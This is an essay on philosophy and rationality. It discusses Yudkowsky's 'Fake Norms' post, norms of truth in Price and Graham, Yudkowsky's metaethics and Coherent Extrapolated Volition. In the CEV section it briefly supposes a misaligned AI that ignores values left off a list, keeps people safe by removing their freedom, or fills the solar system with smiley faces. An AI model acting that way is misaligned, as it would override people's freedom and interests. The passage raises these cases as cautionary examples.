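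Two philosophers have argued that ordinary conversation already depends on norms of truth. In "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003), Huw Price imagines speakers who criticise each other only for being insincere or for lacking good grounds. Suppose one says a bridge is safe and another says it isn't. If both are sincere and have what they consider good grounds, neither has any complaint against the other, just as two diners have none when they order different dishes.

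Real speakers who disagree assume that at least one of them is mistaken, and each disapproves of the other's claim even if the other person has been careful. Price concludes that people follow a further norm against asserting what isn't true. He thinks this norm is useful because it gives people who disagree a reason to keep arguing until they find out who is wrong.

Price (2026) recalls presenting an early version in 1999 at a workshop with Richard Rorty, who thought that justifying our beliefs to one another was all we could aim for. Knowles (2026) returns to the dispute between Price and Rorty in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*. *Truth's dialectical role* (2024) proposes that people who call a claim true are acknowledging the speaker's authority, whereas Price thinks they are expressing approval of the claim.

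If Price is right, people have more than a norm for the word "truth". But each speaker can only apply Price's norm by criticising claims that she thinks are false. The campaigners would criticise the climate sceptic because they think he is wrong, and say nothing to their colleague if they think she is right about the flood. Price's norm would produce the same one-sided anger that Yudkowsky describes, even if nobody objected to self-deception. It also explains that anger better than a norm that global warming is bad, because people get angry about errors on all sorts of subjects.

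Graham gets closer to what Yudkowsky is looking for. He starts from the norm that people should give each other true and relevant information, which he thinks plainly meets Pettit's definition. People usually give a stranger correct directions, disapprove of those who mislead others, and feel embarrassed if they later realise they sent someone the wrong way.

People can't reliably give good information unless they have it, so Graham argues that they also need norms of believing on adequate evidence and looking for more when they don't have enough. We can't put off checking our evidence until someone asks, because we soon forget where our beliefs came from and what supported them. We also can't apply the norms only to important subjects, because we don't know what others will need to ask us.

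This is a good argument that people would benefit from a norm of believing on the evidence, but it doesn't show that they have one. By Graham's definition, they would also have to disapprove of people who break it, and many of Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants approved of such people. Graham acknowledges that he is arguing "from the armchair" and that describing the norms people actually follow would take case studies.

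Graham also suggests that groups with cooperative norms, such as sharing good information, outcompeted groups without them. He quotes Darwin in support, but Darwin thought the qualities that would help a tribe win included patriotism, fidelity and obedience. If competition between groups favoured sharing good information, it may also have favoured standing by a friend when the evidence is against him.

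## Is the post part of Yudkowsky's metaethics?

Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. LessWrong contrasts it with ethical questions, such as whether one ought to rob banks to help the poor. Metaethical questions include what "ought" means and what kind of fact could settle whether one ought to rob the banks.

*Fake Norms* isn't part of the long series of posts on metaethics that Yudkowsky wrote in the summer of 2008. Readers can easily assume it is, because it came out in the middle of the series.

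"Fake Norms" isn't on the standard list, the LessWrong Wiki's *Metaethics sequence*, which contains 38 posts, mostly from between 20 June and 22 August 2008. (The list on LessWrong's *Metaethics* page comes from the wiki, so it isn't independent confirmation.) The wiki's list goes straight from "Existential Angst Factory" to "Can Counterfactuals Be True?", which Yudkowsky published on 19 and 24 July, according to the archive on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. The archive shows that he published one post a day in between, all missing from the list: "Touching the Old", "Should We Ban Physics?", "Fake Norms" and "When (Not) To Use Probabilities".

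That alone doesn't prove much. Yudkowsky was posting nearly every day on whatever interested him, and the list includes only 27 of the 43 posts he published from 20 June to 30 July. One of the other 16 is "The Psychological Unity of Humankind", whose main idea he relies on in the central post of the series.

Yudkowsky's own citations are better evidence. He presents *Fake Norms* as a follow-up only to "Applause Lights". A week later he published *The Meaning of Right*, which he calls the culmination of a long series. He begins it by naming nine earlier posts that it builds on, and *Fake Norms* isn't among them. The list ends with an ellipsis, so it may be incomplete, but he doesn't mention *Fake Norms* later in the post either.

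### What does "right" refer to?

Yudkowsky's theory starts with a child tied to a railway track and a switch that stops the train. If it is right to flip the switch, it is also right to pull a string that flips it, and to press a button that pulls the string. Someone who keeps asking why these actions are right will eventually reach the answer that the child should live, which no further consequence seems to explain.

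To explain where the "should" comes from, Yudkowsky imagines a simple machine for saving children. It works backwards from situations in which the child lives and labels every action that leads to one, so its "should" would stand for "leads to the child living". A person's "should" stands for something similar but far larger, which includes whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives and whether justice was done. It also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind if they heard them. Nobody could write all of this down, though people use it whenever they judge something right or wrong.

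Yudkowsky thinks rightness is closer to arithmetic than to a matter of opinion. Suppose people who didn't know how to count could see at a glance what remainder a group of objects leaves when divided by five. Seventeen objects would look "two-ish" to them. Anyone who said "three" would be wrong, even though the twoness isn't a physical ingredient of the objects.

Similarly, Yudkowsky says that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them still wouldn't be right. "Right" refers to that long list of considerations, and the pill would change what he wants without changing the list. Other people's opinions can't change it either. If three people find a pie and one insists on having all of it, Yudkowsky thinks a fair division is still a third each, no matter what that person calls fair.

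Yudkowsky doesn't expect moral arguments to move every possible mind. They would not move an AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible. This is why he thinks metaethics matters in practice. He was working on Friendly AI, his term for a very capable AI built to have goals that are good for humanity, and he needed to know what he was trying to get a machine to do.

### Where the post fits and where it doesn't

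Yudkowsky doesn't connect this theory to fake norms, so any link between them is an interpretation. The most natural one is that what people praise and what they enforce are both facts about people, and neither determines what is good. For example, a slave-owning society that punished anyone who helped a slave escape had a real norm, but the norm was still wrong by Yudkowsky's theory.

Read this way, *The Meaning of Right* supplies a standard for the judgment that the earlier post asked for. Yudkowsky had told readers to notice when words and deeds differ and to judge deliberately between them, but not what to judge by. His theory implies that they should use everything they care about, along with the best arguments they can find.

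One commenter under *Fake Norms, or "Truth" vs. Truth* suggested that moral progress happens largely because people, as they get richer, can bring their behaviour into line with what they say and condemn those who don't. He thought this had mostly been good in American history, because Americans had professed better norms than they followed. But he believed that some cultures had praised worse behaviour than they practised, so acting on their professed norms would make things worse. To tell the two cases apart, he needed a standard of "better" that came from neither what people said nor what they did.

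The two posts also make a similar distinction between mentioning something and using it. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky imagines a man who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that this is his moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies that the man has mentioned an intuition without using it. To use one, he would have to say something about the marriage itself, for example that it hurts nobody if both people consent. The quotation marks around "truth" similarly separate talking about a word from acting on it.

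The post contains no theory of what moral words mean, and its argument doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's own theory. A relativist, who thinks that "right" means whatever one's society enforces, could accept the post's whole account of how children learn norms. She would conclude that people do nothing wrong by refusing to accept the truth if their society has no norm of accepting it.

The two posts are about different things even where they look most alike. In *The Meaning of Right*, a person notices that Martha and Fred have a duty to look after their child, and that Jane and Bob do too, and wonders whether all parents have that duty. This resembles the child in "Fake Norms" who hears stories about people who faced hard facts and works out the general rule. But that child is learning what others expect of her, while the person thinking about Martha and Fred wants to know what parents really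 owe their children. If the neighbours all neglected their children and nobody minded, someone learning what others expect would conclude that neglect is normal, but someone asking what parents really owe could conclude that the neighbours were behaving badly.

### Why can't an AI just copy people's values?

In his August 2008 post *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky writes that moral disagreement, error and progress are the main reasons for his metaethics, and that Friendly AI would be simple without them. If people's statements about right and wrong were always correct, programmers could give an AI a list of those statements.

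Yudkowsky was answering the philosopher Richard Chappell, who had raised a problem about two people, Bob and Sally. Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If Bob's "wrong" means "forbidden by Bob's morality", Bob is right about his morality, Sally may be right about hers, and they aren't disagreeing.

Yudkowsky replied that Bob can be mistaken about his own morality, because it is more like a short computer program with a very long output, most of which Bob hasn't seen, than the list of opinions he would give if asked. Bob may be wrong about what a fetus can feel, or confused about what consciousness is and so about what makes someone a person. Or his Christian upbringing may still be influencing him, even though he has decided it shouldn't. Yudkowsky added that he and Hanson seem to disagree about how far to trust Bob's own account of his morals.

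The point about upbringing is relevant to the earlier post. A child who absorbs her community's norms, real or fake, may still hold them as an adult and mistake them for her own considered judgement. On Yudkowsky's view, she could later find that she rejects some of them.

Chappell replied in the comments that he had meant a case where nobody disputes what Bob's morality forbids, and that Bob and Sally could still disagree even if one of them was unmoved by argument. He also asked what happens if Bob holds contradictory views that no fact or argument will change. Chappell would say that Bob is mistaken anyway, but he doubted that Yudkowsky could say so if Bob's morality depends on what Bob would believe after hearing the facts and arguments. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn people's real values by imagining them better informed, because some people, like the believer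 in Yudkowsky's post, will say that they don't care about the evidence.

### What would people want if they knew more?

Yudkowsky had already proposed a way for an AI to deal with moral error. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) suggested that a Friendly AI should begin by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act where people's wishes agreed.

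In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would respect Fred's decision, but it wouldn't give him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better.

In a harder example, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve out of hatred, but gives the made-up reason that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that the AI can examine Fred's mind and predict that this hope would grow stronger over the years, and that with less hatred Fred would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve.

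Fred's professed ideal prevails here, but it would have counted for much less if the AI had found that he only liked the sound of being free of hatred and that the wish would fade as he learned more. This applies the distinction between a norm for the word and a norm for the conduct to one person's mind, although Yudkowsky didn't have those terms in 2004.

Yudkowsky scorns plans to give an AI a short list of fine principles, which he compares to the Ten Commandments. Such principles seem sensible to humans because people share hundreds of emotions and assumptions that a machine would lack. Even if the AI understood the principles, it would ignore everything left off the list, and might keep people safe by taking away their freedom. Training it on people's reactions could go wrong too. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that learned to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley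 faces. The child who hears people praise truth and learns only to applaud makes a similar mistake, because she learns what her examples had in common but not what they were meant to teach.

Yudkowsky also did not want an AI to copy how people behave now. He recalls how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and asks whether some ordinary practice of today will look just as bad to our descendants. He wanted the AI to discover such practices early.

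Someone who refuses the evidence is a problem for this proposal, and Yudkowsky discusses such a person. Suppose Fred won't consider that the diamond might be in box B, won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition on this question "muddled", and under the rules he sketched, muddled wishes carry less weight. That limits the influence of Fred's stubbornness, but it doesn't answer Chappell, because it doesn't settle what Fred's real view is.

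A deeper difficulty is that the proposal assumes people's wishes get better when they learn the facts, and not everyone wants to learn them. Many of Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants thought a newlywed should believe in his marriage beyond what the evidence supports. They might not want an AI to act on what he would want without that belief. Yudkowsky says the AI should extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated, and should shut down or replace itself if their extrapolated selves rejected the whole idea. But those selves would already have learned the facts, so the AI would never consult the people who objected to learning them.

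Yudkowsky didn't recommend that people treat each other this way. He writes that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's answer is final, because people are too bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. So a reader who spots a fake norm in a friend shouldn't assume she knows what the friend really values.

### "The Truth" in 2012

Yudkowsky worried that his 2008 posts on metaethics hadn't got their main point across, and he tried again from another direction in a later series, "Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners". One post in that series, *Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2012), draws a distinction very like the one in *Fake Norms*, but marks it with a capital letter instead of quotation marks. He names a different post as its predecessor, so the resemblance may not be deliberate.

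Yudkowsky complains about people who preach the importance of "the Truth", and suggests removing the word "true" from any sentence that doesn't need it. "I believe that the sky is blue, and that's true" conveys little more than "The sky is blue". The word is still necessary for general claims, such as "True beliefs tend to produce better predictions".

"All too many people respect the Truth," Yudkowsky writes, and his examples include people who think the American government planted explosives in the World Trade Center. Unlike the founder who would rather not look at the odds, they think they are the ones facing facts, so telling them to care more about truth would only encourage them. He says a rationalist instead respects the processes that find the truth, such as curiosity and fair tests.

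His best example is Michel Gauquelin's claim that the position of Mars at a person's birth affects their chance of becoming a famous athlete. Yudkowsky is confident that it doesn't. But critics accused CSICOP, a committee of sceptics, of agreeing to a test and then finding reasons to reject the result when it favoured Gauquelin. Dennis Rawlins, one of the committee's founders, left over the affair. Someone who cared only about the Truth might not mind, since the committee still rejected astrology. Yudkowsky thinks a rationalist should object, and should even consider astrology very slightly more likely to be true.

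This is the global warming test with sceptics in place of the climate campaigners. Yudkowsky objects to unfair reasoning on his own side, so he is applying a standard to how people reach their beliefs, whichever conclusion they favour.

He also describes what such a norm looks like in conversation. If a rationalist he respects says she is worried that he doesn't seem very curious about something, he thinks he should stop, check, and try to become more curious. She is mildly sanctioning his conduct, without praising any word. Yudkowsky admits that he is describing how rationalists talk when everything goes right. He also thought that almost everyone with any skill at rationality in 2012 enjoyed it for its own sake, since schools didn't teach it and careers didn't reward it in any standard way.
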